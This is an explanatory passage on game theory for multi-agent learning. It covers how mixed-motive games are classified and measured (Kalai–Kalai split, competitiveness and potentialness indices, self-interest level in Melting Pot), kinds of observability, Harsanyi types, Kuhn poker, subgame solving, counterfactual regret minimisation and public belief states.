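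The definitions diverge further with three or more players. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an online course, describes a fully competitive setting as one in which whatever is good for one agent is bad for all the others. This almost never happens with three players, because if a change helps one player and hurts the other two, those two agree in opposing it. Dafoe and colleagues note that the condition can only hold if players are indifferent between many of the outcomes. Diplomacy with a fixed total score is therefore competitive if the definition requires only that total payoff stay constant, but mixed-motive under the course's definition.

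Team games are another borderline case. Du and colleagues classify games between two competing teams as mixed, although these games have only two distinct payoff functions, one the negative of the other. They also describe a variant of the cooperative setting in which agents have different and possibly private reward functions but aim to raise the average reward. Here "cooperative" refers to the designer's goal, not to the agents' rewards.

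### How many games are mixed-motive

A game with two players and two actions each has eight payoffs. In a common-interest or zero-sum game, one player's four payoffs determine the other's. If all eight are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of getting either type is zero, so almost every game of this size is mixed-motive.

A fairer count of two-player games with two actions each uses only the order in which players rank the outcomes. Suppose each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, without ties. Each player has 24 possible rankings, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 pairs. Swapping the names of either player's two actions does not change the game, so there are 576 / 4 = 144 distinct games. Robinson and Goforth popularised this taxonomy, and Dafoe and colleagues use it to show that players have some common interest in the overwhelming majority of these games.

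For any ranking of the outcomes by the first player, one of the second player's 24 possible rankings is identical and one is the reverse. So 6 of the 144 games are pure common interest, 6 are pure conflict and the other 132 are mixed-motive. In 30 of the mixed-motive games, both players have the same favourite outcome.

This count weights every game equally, so it does not measure how often people or programs face each one. Dafoe and colleagues believe pure conflict is also rare in the real world, but they present this as a judgement rather than a measurement.

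### Three games inside the mixed-motive class

The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt are three of the 132. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, so "cooperate" means swerving. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone instead. The table uses the ranks as payoffs, from 4 for a player's best outcome to 1 for the worst.

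| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects (cooperator first) | Both defect | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 | both defect |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | one cooperates, one defects |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | both cooperate; both defect |

Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma differ in why players defect. Hughes and colleagues distinguish between greed, which is defecting because the other player cooperates, and fear, which is defecting in case the other player does. Players can defect out of greed in Chicken, out of fear in the Stag Hunt, and for either reason in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

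The label "mixed-motive" covers games that call for different remedies. In the Stag Hunt, a promise to cooperate may be enough, since neither hunter gains by breaking it if the other keeps it. In Chicken, a driver who visibly commits to going straight forces the other to swerve, so commitment can help one player and hurt the other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, a promise does not change either player's incentive to defect unless it is enforced.

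### Splitting a game into a cooperative and a competitive part

One alternative is to measure how competitive a game is. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split any two-player game into a cooperative and a competitive part. If $A$ and $B$ are the two players' payoff tables, then

$$(A, B) = \left(\frac{A+B}{2}, \frac{A+B}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{A-B}{2}, \frac{B-A}{2}\right).$$

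The players have identical payoffs in the first part and opposite payoffs in the second, and there is only one way to split a game like this. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the common-interest part is:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

and the zero-sum part is:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
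|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0, 0 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, −2.5 | 0, 0 |

In the common-interest part, A gains 0.5 by cooperating if B cooperates and 1.5 if B defects. In the zero-sum part, A gains 2.5 by defecting, whatever B does. The gain from defecting is larger in both cases, so A defects.

Kalai and Kalai also use the split to work out what each player should get if the players can sign binding agreements and pay each other. Each player receives the best payoff in the common-interest part plus the minimax value of the zero-sum part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 + 0 = 3.

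The zero-sum part matters more when the players are unequal. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives the example of two hot-dog vendors who can each go to a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share the customers. Acting separately, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. The best total is $680, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport. The split then gives vendor 1 $340 + $100 = $440 and vendor 2 $340 − $100 = $240, so vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160 to stay away from the beach.

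Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022), in *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, turn the same split into a number between 0 and 1. For two players, they subtract each player's average payoff from all of that player's payoffs, call the results $a$ and $b$, and compute

$$\frac{\sum (a-b)^2}{2\left(\sum a^2 + \sum b^2\right)},$$

where the sums run over all outcomes. The result is the share of the variation in payoffs that belongs to the zero-sum part. It is 0 if the two players' payoffs always rise and fall by equal amounts, and 1 if one rises by exactly as much as the other falls. The Prisoner's Dilemma above scores 50/59, or about 0.85.

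The index can differ widely between games in which an agreement is worth the same to the players. In an appendix, Demuynck and colleagues give three games in which the Kalai and Kalai solution pays the players 95 and 145. The index is 0.51 in the first, 0 in the second and 0.997 in the third. With side payments, all three games end the same way, but without them cooperation is easy in the second and very hard in the third. The index also has some experimental support. In a contest where players divide resources between production and fighting over the proceeds, the index rises from 0.24 to 0.43 when fighting is made more decisive, and people in the experiment then fought more and earned less.

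But a single number can hide important differences between games. With the ranks above as payoffs, the Prisoner's Dilemma scores 0.9, while Chicken and the Stag Hunt both score 0.4, even though Chicken involves greed and the Stag Hunt involves fear. The index can also be exactly 0.5 when the players have no effect on each other, for example when each gets 1 for one action and −1 for the other, regardless of what the other player does. A score of 0.5 therefore need not mean an even mix of motives.

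### Rescaled utilities

The split also assumes that one unit of A's payoff is comparable to one unit of B's. This is justified in Kalai and Kalai because they treat payoffs as money. In general, however, utilities only represent a player's own preferences, including preferences between gambles, and multiplying all of a player's utilities by the same positive number leaves those preferences unchanged.

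If we double all of B's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player's incentives change. But the total payoff is now 9 when both cooperate and 10 when A cooperates and B defects, so the common-interest part is now highest when B exploits A instead of when both cooperate. The index also falls from 0.85 to 0.78.

The competitive label has the same weakness. If B's payoff is always −2 times A's, the payoffs do not sum to a constant, but halving B's payoffs gives a zero-sum game. A researcher who only wants to know how the players will behave should check whether some rescaling makes the game zero-sum. Someone who adds payoffs to judge welfare needs a reason to think the units are comparable.

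### Same incentives, different class

Other changes affect the classification even more. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma again, subtract 3 from a player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates, and add 3 whenever the other player defects:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 4, 4 |

A still gains 2 by defecting if B cooperates, and 1 if B defects. Each player's best responses are the same, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But it now gives both players their highest possible payoff, so the dilemma has disappeared. The index drops from 0.85 to 0.06.

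Two games are strategically equivalent in this sense if each player's payoffs differ between them only by an amount that depends on what the *others* do. A player cannot influence that amount, so it does not affect the player's choice. Changing it can make a game competitive, cooperative or mixed-motive. In the following version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

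| Change to a player's payoff when the other cooperates | Both cooperate | Only A cooperates | Only B cooperates | Both defect | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | mixed-motive |
| subtract 2 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | competitive |
| subtract 4 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | cooperative |

In every row, a player gains exactly 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. Agents that care only about their own payoffs have the same reason to defect in all three versions, but mutual defection is a loss for both in the first row and the best outcome for both in the last.

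Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, build this equivalence into a decomposition with three parts. It works for any finite normal-form game:

1. For each player, and for each combination of the others' actions, compute the player's average payoff over its own actions. These averages are the non-strategic part. Subtract them from the payoffs.
2. Picture every combination of actions as a point, and link two points if only one player's action differs. Label each link with that player's gain from switching.
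3. Separate these gains into a part that behaves like differences in height and a part that runs in circles. The first gives the potential part of the game and the second the harmonic part.

A game with only a potential part, or with a potential part and a non-strategic part, is a potential game. Each combination of the players' actions can then be assigned a number, called its potential, so that when one player switches actions, that player's gain equals the change in potential. The players act as if they were all trying to maximise the potential, and the combination with the highest potential is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

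Matching pennies is an example of a harmonic game. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. From any outcome, the loser gains 2 by switching, and four such switches return the players to where they started. It is therefore impossible to assign each outcome a number that rises with every such switch. Harmonic games almost never have an equilibrium without randomising, but it is always an equilibrium for every player to choose all their actions with equal probability.

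For the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the non-strategic part gives a player 4 if the other cooperates and 0.5 if the other defects. What remains is:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −0.5, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's gain from switching actions equals the change in a potential function that is 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 when only one player defects and 3 for mutual defection. The harmonic part is therefore zero, and the game is a potential game. Chicken, the Stag Hunt and all other symmetric games with two players and two actions are also potential games.

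When both players have $h$ actions, the decomposition is closely related to the Kalai and Kalai split. If $A$ and $B$ now stand for the tables after step 1, and $S = (A+B)/2$ and $D = (A-B)/2$, then Candogan and colleagues show that the potential part is $(S+\Gamma,\, S-\Gamma)$ and the harmonic part is $(D-\Gamma,\, -D+\Gamma)$. The correction $\Gamma$ has the entries

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{2h}\left(\sum_k A_{ik} - \sum_k B_{kj}\right).$$

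In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $\Gamma$ equals $D$, so nothing is left for the harmonic part.

*Potentialness* is a measure based on this decomposition. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) reports that it is zero exactly when a game is harmonic. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no harmonic part, so potentialness places it as far as possible from pure conflict, although the index of Demuynck and colleagues places it close. The index includes the non-strategic part, where one player's cooperation is worth 3.5 to the other, and potentialness leaves this part out.

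Candogan and colleagues consider their decomposition more natural than a split into zero-sum and common-interest games because it separates out the non-strategic part of a game, which has no effect on incentives. A researcher can ignore this part when predicting what self-interested agents will do, but not when judging whether they need help to reach a good outcome. Candogan and colleagues prove that the non-strategic part of any game can be changed so that the game's equilibria without randomising are exactly the Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning those where no player can do better without another doing worse. One therefore cannot tell from equilibrium behaviour whether the players are in a dilemma.

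### Dilemmas with many players

The non-strategic part does affect behaviour once players share their rewards, because each then has a stake in what its actions do to the others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use this to measure how severe a dilemma is. Each of $n$ players keeps a fraction $s$ of its own reward $R_i$ and divides the rest equally among the others, so it ends up with

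$$R'_i = s R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

The *self-interest level* is the largest $s$ at which everyone still prefers to cooperate. It lies between $1/n$, where each player receives the group's average, and 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 from cooperating and 5$s$ from defecting, so cooperation is better when $s$ is below 0.6. If the other player defects, cooperation is better when $s$ is below 0.8. The self-interest level is therefore 0.6, and the players must give each other just over 40% of their earnings to escape the dilemma.

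Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma with more than two players by three conditions. First, the total reward is always higher if a player cooperates than if it defects. Second, every player gets a higher reward by defecting in at least one situation. Third, every player prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.

A Schelling diagram, named after a 1973 article by Schelling, shows whether a game meets these conditions. The horizontal axis gives the number of other players who cooperate, and two curves show what one more player gets by cooperating or by defecting. For example, ten players each have $1 and can keep it or put it into a fund that triples the money and divides it equally among them, so each contribution pays everyone $0.30.

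| Other contributors | Payoff if you contribute | Payoff if you keep the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.30 | $1.00 |
| 3 | $1.20 | $1.90 |
| 6 | $2.10 | $2.80 |
| 9 | $3.00 | $3.70 |

Each player is always $0.70 better off keeping the dollar, yet everyone gets $3 if all contribute and only $1 if nobody does. The diagram also shows that four contributors get $1.20 each, more than if nobody contributed, even though the other six contribute nothing. A two-player table cannot show this.

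In other games, the payoff curves for cooperating and defecting cross. The game resembles Chicken with many players if defecting gives the higher payoff only when many others cooperate, and the Stag Hunt if cooperating gives the higher payoff only when many others do too.

The self-interest level of the fund game is 0.3, because a player gives up $1 of its own money to create $0.30 for everyone. If the group grows to 100 players and each contribution still pays everyone $0.30, the level stays at 0.3. The competitiveness index behaves differently. For a fund game with $N$ players where each unit contributed pays everyone $\alpha$, Demuynck and colleagues derive the formula

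$$\frac{N-1}{(\alpha N - 1)^2 + (N-1)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, this falls from 0.69 for 10 players to 0.11 for 100. In the larger group, a player's payoff depends mostly on the group's total contribution, which affects everyone equally, but each player's incentive to hold back is as strong as before. A researcher who reports a "degree of conflict" needs to specify which of these quantities they mean.

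### Measuring dilemmas in simulated worlds

A simulated world with many steps has no simple table from which to calculate the self-interest level, so Willis and colleagues estimate it by training agents. They first train selfish agents, adding players one at a time, and then lower $s$ in stages. The estimate is the highest $s$ at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total they observe. Starting with selfish policies lets them check whether agents can escape a bad equilibrium, not just whether a good one exists.

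They tested this on three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated social situations. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly when few are left and never grow back in a bare patch. Groups of two to four selfish agents kept the patches alive, but groups of five to seven stripped them. With all seven agents, the total reward was 295 at $s = 0.33$ and 540 at $s = 0.29$, so they put the self-interest level between these values. At $s = 0.29$, an agent values its own apple about 2.5 times as much as another agent's.

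In Clean Up, seven agents can pick apples or clean a polluted river, and apples only grow if the river is clean enough. The game's self-interest level, the largest share of its own rewards each agent can keep while individual and collective interests stay aligned, was estimated at between 0.25 and 0.29. With reward sharing, one agent became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and received only its share of the others' rewards.

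Externality Mushrooms is not a dilemma, although it also looked like one. Its five agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everyone. Reward sharing didn't help, and a Schelling diagram showed that the total reward was highest with one defector, which violates the first of the three conditions. Mushrooms grow back in the colour that was eaten, so a selfish agent does best in the long run by eating green ones and benefiting when others do the same. Without the gradual introduction of players, the agents did not learn this and ended up in a bad equilibrium that could easily have been mistaken for a dilemma. The designer's intention and the failure of selfish learners are therefore not enough to classify a simulated world.

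The estimates depend on the training method as well as the game. When Willis and colleagues started with policies trained alone instead of in selfish groups, agents also learned to cooperate at a slightly higher $s$, but more slowly. Each result comes from only five training runs per setting.

Kim and Sycara measure conflict at a single moment of learning. For each agent, they compare the direction of learning that would raise its own return with the one that would raise the group's average return. The agent faces a conflict if the inner product of the two directions is negative. With the ranks above as payoffs, this always happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt it happens only while the partner cooperates less than half the time, and in Chicken only while the partner cooperates more than half the time. The test therefore distinguishes two games that have the same competitiveness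 index, but its result also depends on the players' current behaviour.

They use it to address a problem like that of the full-time cleaner, who gets no reward from cleaning. When the two directions conflict, their algorithm follows the direction for whichever return is currently lower, after removing the component that would reduce the other return. In their experiments, the algorithm achieved higher total rewards than the methods they compared it with, while keeping individual rewards fair.

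### One scale or two

All these measures place games on a single scale, but some researchers doubt that one scale is enough. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, trace the dispute to management research on "coopetition", a term Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff introduced for firms that cooperate to create value and compete over how to divide it. On a single scale, more competition means less cooperation. The alternative view, which goes back to Brandenburger and Nalebuff, is that the two can vary independently, so a relationship can be high or low on both.

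Pant and Yu use one scale for their own 20 simulated environments because their mathematical models require it. Users can keep the underlying payoffs fixed and train agents on private rewards, rewards that also account for partners' payoffs, or fully shared rewards. They can then test whether the ranking of learning algorithms depends on how cooperative the rewards are.

The Kalai and Kalai split helps clarify what is at stake because it gives the size of each of its two parts, whereas an index keeps only their relative size. Suppose two firms can earn an extra $100 million by working together and dispute $80 million of it, while two street vendors can earn an extra $100 and dispute $80. If the games are otherwise identical, multiplying every payoff in the vendors' game by a million produces the firms' game. The two games therefore have the same equilibria and the same index, and a single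 scale factor is enough to compare their incentives.

A second scale is useful when absolute amounts matter, for example when deciding whether a contract that costs $10,000 to draw up is worthwhile. It is worthwhile for the firms but not for the vendors. Such a comparison requires payoffs to be in the same units across games. Monetary payoffs usually are, but the arbitrary reward points of two simulated worlds are not.

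## Observability: what each player knows when it acts

Gemp and colleagues give observability two values, perfect and imperfect information. Researchers sort games by at least four separate properties under this heading, however, and a game can have one of them and lack another:

- Perfect information: players move one at a time, and each knows every earlier move, including chance moves.
- Full observability: each agent sees the current state of the world, though agents may still move simultaneously.
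- Complete information: the rules and everyone's payoffs are common knowledge, which means that all players know them, all know that all know them, and so on.
- Perfect recall: a player never forgets what it has observed or done.

Like the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies is fully observable but has imperfect information. Suppose Player 1 wins if the coins match and Player 2 wins if they don't. When they move at the same time, neither can do better than to choose heads half the time, and the game is worth 0 to both. In the game tree, Player 2's decision nodes after heads and after tails belong to the same information set.

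If Player 2 sees Player 1's coin before choosing, Player 2's information set splits in two. Player 2 can then pick the opposite side every time, which raises the game's value to Player 2 from 0 to 1, even though the coins and payoffs are unchanged. Anyone who reports a "fully observable" environment should therefore also report whether the agents see each other's moves.

| Game | Perfect information | Full observability | Complete information |
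|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | yes | yes | yes |
| Matching pennies | no | yes | yes |
| Poker | no | no | yes |
| Chess against a parent who may want to lose | yes, as far as the moves go | yes, as far as the board goes | no |

Authors differ on whether some borderline games have perfect information. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) counts a game as one of imperfect information if the players know different things or if they act at the same time. Backgammon has perfect information by the definition above, because both players see every roll of the dice before the next move, but some authors say it doesn't because nobody knows the future rolls.

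Extra information can never hurt a lone decision-maker, who is free to ignore it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the smallest example: an agent that guesses a fair coin is right half the time if it can't see the coin and always if it can. Extra information can't hurt either player in a two-player zero-sum game, but it can hurt the player who has it in a mixed-motive game. In Chicken, with the ranks used earlier as payoffs, each driver averages 2.5 in the equilibrium where both randomise. If driver A knows that driver B will see A's choice before acting, A goes straight, and B has to swerve and gets only 2.

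### Perfect recall

The table has no column for perfect recall because it is a property of the player, not of what the player can observe. Perfect recall matters when a player randomises, which it can do either by drawing a complete plan at random before the game or by making a fresh random choice at each decision. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can produce the same distribution of outcomes either way.

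Without perfect recall, the two ways of randomising can differ. For example, we can treat the two football teammates from earlier as a single player who runs twice and forgets the direction of the first run before the second. This player can succeed half the time by choosing a plan for both runs at random in advance, but can guarantee success only a quarter of the time by randomising at each run.

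A program's design can also make a player forget. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a corridor of four cells in which an agent senses only whether there is a wall directly to its left or right. The two middle cells look the same. An agent with memory can tell them apart by counting its steps, but a network that receives only the current observation cannot, so its best policy may be to move at random there. A language model whose context window cuts off the start of the episode has the same problem. Two agents in the same environment can therefore face different games if one has a longer memory.

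### Unknown payoffs as a hidden chance move

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, showed how to treat a player who doesn't know the others' payoffs like a poker player, who knows the rules but not all the cards. Each player has one of several possible "types". At the start, a chance move draws everyone's type from a known distribution, and each player sees only its own. This turns incomplete information into imperfect information, because the players know the rules of the larger game completely but don't know the full result of an earlier chance move. In the chess example, a chance move decides whether the parent wants to win or lose, and only the parent sees the result. The converted game therefore no longer has perfect information, even though every chess move is visible.

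*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* works through a case in which a firm considers entering a market. The entrant is strong with probability 0.6 and weak otherwise, and the incumbent must decide whether to fight without knowing which. Payoffs are listed with the entrant's first:

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong entrant enters** | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| **Weak entrant enters** | −2, 2 | 2, 1 |
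| **Either stays out** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

A strong entrant gains by entering, whether the incumbent fights or accommodates. If both types enter, the incumbent earns an average of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 by fighting and 1 by accommodating. It therefore accommodates, so the weak type also gains by entering. If the incumbent could see that the entrant was weak, it would fight. The weak entrant gets its payoff of 2 only because the incumbent doesn't know its type, so it has a reason to conceal that it is weak.

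The equilibrium depends on the probability of each type. If both types enter, the incumbent prefers to fight whenever fewer than a third of entrants are strong. With 20% strong entrants, every equilibrium involves randomising, with the weak type entering half the time and the incumbent fighting half the time. Similarly, an agent that trains against a population of partners learns a response to the mixture, so a change in the proportions can change its policy even if every partner behaves as before.

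Harsanyi's conversion requires a distribution over types that all players accept. If the entrant thinks 60% of entrants are strong and the incumbent thinks 20% are, each also needs a belief about the other's belief, and so on without end. The online library Econlib explains that a type in Harsanyi's sense covers a player's preferences and the probabilities it assigns to the other players' types. The model can therefore represent these beliefs, but writing them all down for a real negotiation is harder.

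### Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn also devised the smallest poker game that people still use as a test case, in *Simplified Two-Person Poker*. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and nobody sees the third. Player 1 checks or bets one more chip. If Player 1 bets, Player 2 folds or calls. If Player 1 checks, Player 2 checks or bets, and Player 1 then folds or calls any bet. If neither player folds, the higher card wins.

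A player knows its own card and the betting so far. Player 1 has three information sets at the start, one per card, and three more after a check and a bet. Player 2 has three after a check and three after a bet. Each of these 12 information sets contains two nodes, because the opponent may hold either of the other two cards. With two actions at each of six information sets, a player has 2⁶ = 64 strategies, so the payoff table is 64 by 64. The sequence form, a more compact description, uses 13 variables per player.

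Many decisions are easy. Nobody should fold a king or call with a jack, and betting with the queen achieves little, since a king will call and a jack will fold. That leaves five probabilities:

- $p_1$: Player 1 bets with the jack (a bluff).
- $p_2$: Player 1 checks with the queen and then calls a bet.
- $p_3$: Player 1 bets with the king.
- $q_1$: Player 2 bets with the jack after a check (also a bluff).
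- $q_2$: Player 2 calls a bet with the queen.

Averaging over the six possible deals gives Player 1's expected winnings, which mathproblems.info's *Problem 203 Answer* derives as

$$\frac{1}{6}\left[q_1(3p_2 - p_3 - 1) + q_2(p_3 - 3p_1) + p_1 - p_2\right].$$

If Player 2 sets $q_1 = q_2 = 1/3$, Player 1's probabilities cancel out, so Player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per hand whatever it does with those three choices. Player 1 can limit its average loss to that amount by choosing any $p_1$ between 0 and 1/3 and setting $p_3 = 3p_1$ and $p_2 = p_1 + 1/3$. The value of the game to Player 1 is therefore −1/18.

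Bluffing is necessary for this result. If Player 2 never bluffs, a bet after a check always means a king, so Player 1 can safely fold every queen. By also betting every king and a third of its jacks, Player 1 then wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, however often Player 2 calls. Giving up the bluff costs Player 2 a ninth of a chip per hand. If Player 1 always bets the king but never the jack, Player 2 stops calling with the queen, and the most Player 1 can guarantee is an average of −1/9 of a chip per hand. Bluffing with the jack makes money partly because it gets opponents to call when the bettor has the king.

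The right bluffing rate for Player 2 makes Player 1 indifferent between calling and folding. When Player 1 checks with a queen and faces a bet, Player 2 has either a king or a jack. Folding loses 1, and calling wins or loses 2. If Player 2 bets with every king and a third of its jacks, a quarter of these bets are bluffs, so calling yields an average of 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1, the same as folding.

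### Why hidden-information subgames can't be solved alone

With perfect information, a player can solve a game by backward induction. It starts at the final decisions, finds the best move at each, and records the resulting value. It then treats those decisions as endings and repeats the process for the decisions before them. This works because the player to move knows exactly where it is in the game, and a position's value depends only on what can still happen. A chess program, for example, can evaluate a position without knowing how the players got there.

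Backward induction can't be used in Kuhn poker, because a subgame in the strict sense must begin at a node that is alone in its information set, and every decision node in Kuhn poker shares its information set with another node. Poker researchers therefore use "subgame" more loosely, usually for everything that can follow a given sequence of public actions. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to show why one can't solve such a subgame in isolation.

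A fair coin is flipped, and only Player 1 sees how it lands. Player 1 can then sell the coin or play on. Selling earns Player 1 an average of $0.50 if the coin landed heads and loses an average of $0.50 if it landed tails. If Player 1 plays on, Player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is correct and wins $1 if it is wrong. How should Player 2 guess?

| Player 2's rule | Player 1's best reply | Player 1's average |
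|---|---|---|
| always heads | sell heads, play tails | $0.75 |
| always tails | play heads, sell tails | $0.25 |
| heads 25%, tails 75% | indifferent | $0 |

Player 2's optimal strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time. If we swap the two selling prices, the optimal rate becomes 75%, even though the guessing subgame is unchanged and Player 2 acts only after Player 1 has declined to sell. The prices matter because they affect which coins Player 1 would keep.

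Refining a strategy during play can make it worse if the refinement assumes that the opponent has so far followed the blueprint, a rough strategy computed beforehand for the whole game. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the blueprint has Player 1 play on three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. The coin would then show heads 60% of the time when Player 2 has to guess, so the refined strategy is always to guess heads. Player 1 can respond by playing on only when the coin lands tails, which raises Player 2's worst-case average loss from $0.50 under the original blueprint to $0.75.

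Safe methods let the opponent choose, before the subgame begins, between entering it and taking the amount it could have earned there against the blueprint. Player 2 must then find a strategy that gives the opponent no reason to enter, whether the opponent has heads or tails. The resulting strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm improved on this by also counting what the opponent gave up elsewhere, such as the selling price. Their methods were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em.

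### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Another way to avoid the problem is to solve all the subgames together. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, repeats a simple update at every information set:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions.
2. For each action, calculate how much more it would have earned than the current strategy. Weight this amount by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring play to this information set if the player itself were trying to get there.
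3. Add the result to a running total for that action, called its regret.
4. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their positive regrets, or equally if there are none.
5. After many rounds, output the average strategy.

The "counterfactual" weighting in step 2 ensures that small regrets at every information set add up to a small regret for the whole game. In two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. In the coin game, Player 2's guesses and Player 1's decisions to sell would keep adjusting to each other until neither player had much to gain from changing strategy.

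*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* runs the update for rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the learner switches to paper after one round and stays there. When two learners play each other, their current strategies keep cycling, so it is essential to use the average. After 20,000 rounds, the average is 33.4% rock, 32.9% paper and 33.7% scissors, and an opponent could win only about 0.008 per game against it.

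Standard CFR has to cover the whole game tree, which limits the size of game it can handle. Heads-up limit hold'em has about 10¹³ decision points, and researchers have essentially solved it as a whole. The no-limit version has about 10¹⁶¹, so a program must either simplify the game or look ahead from the current position.

### Public belief states

Looking ahead is hard because the value of an action may depend on how often the player chooses it. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever anyone plays scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and every action is worth 0. A chess-style program that looks one move ahead and uses these equilibrium values therefore cannot use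 them to choose 40-40-20 over any other mix.

Their solution is to broaden what counts as a position. In an example card game, each player privately receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, so everyone can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the player holds each card. No player has private information in this version. If the players' strategies are common knowledge, it is strategically identical to the original game.

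A position in the referee's game is a *public belief state*, which consists of the public history and a probability distribution over what each player may privately know. Describing a position here takes 104 probabilities, 52 per player, and describing an "action" takes 156. In Kuhn poker, suppose Player 1 bets every king and a third of its jacks. After a bet, the public belief about Player 1's card is 75% king and 25% jack, and a Player 2 with a queen can reasonably call or fold. If Player 1 never bluffed, the same bet would show that it had a king, and Player 2 should fold. The two cases have the same public history but different beliefs and values.

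In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a unique value, so a program can learn these values and use them in search, much as a chess program does. Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, does this. They proved that the method converges to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, and ReBeL beat a top professional at heads-up no-limit hold'em. In a perfect-information game, players have no hidden information to form beliefs about, so ReBeL reduces to something close to AlphaZero, the program known for chess and Go.

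All of this requires knowing which information is public. The factored-observation stochastic game of Kovařík and colleagues records this explicitly by separating public observations from private ones. As *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains, the private observations in poker contain the players' own cards, and the public observations contain the face-up cards and the bets. In rock-paper-scissors, both are empty.

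Suppose two players each roll one visible and one hidden die. A player who sees its own dice and the opponent's visible one has 6 possibilities to consider for the opponent's hidden die. The public observations alone leave 36 combinations of the two hidden dice, and a player must consider all of them to reason about what the opponent may think.

Two people can both know a fact without it being public. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a friend would gladly pick you up from the airport. You know this, and your friend knows you would like a ride, but unless you have talked about it, you should probably take a taxi.

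### Whether the label settles the choice of algorithm

Until recently, many researchers thought that games with hidden information needed special algorithms. In ordinary self-play, a learner keeps improving against its current strategy, and in games like rock-paper-scissors it can cycle through the same strategies without settling on one. Many deep-learning methods for games with hidden information therefore build on CFR or on two other procedures with convergence guarantees. *Fictitious play* repeatedly trains a best response to the average of all earlier strategies, while *double oracle* trains one to an equilibrium among them.

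Rudolph and colleagues tested whether ordinary policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's action probabilities towards higher expected reward, can do as well. They were encouraged by an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent, which updates a policy $\pi_t$ to

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}[q(A)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

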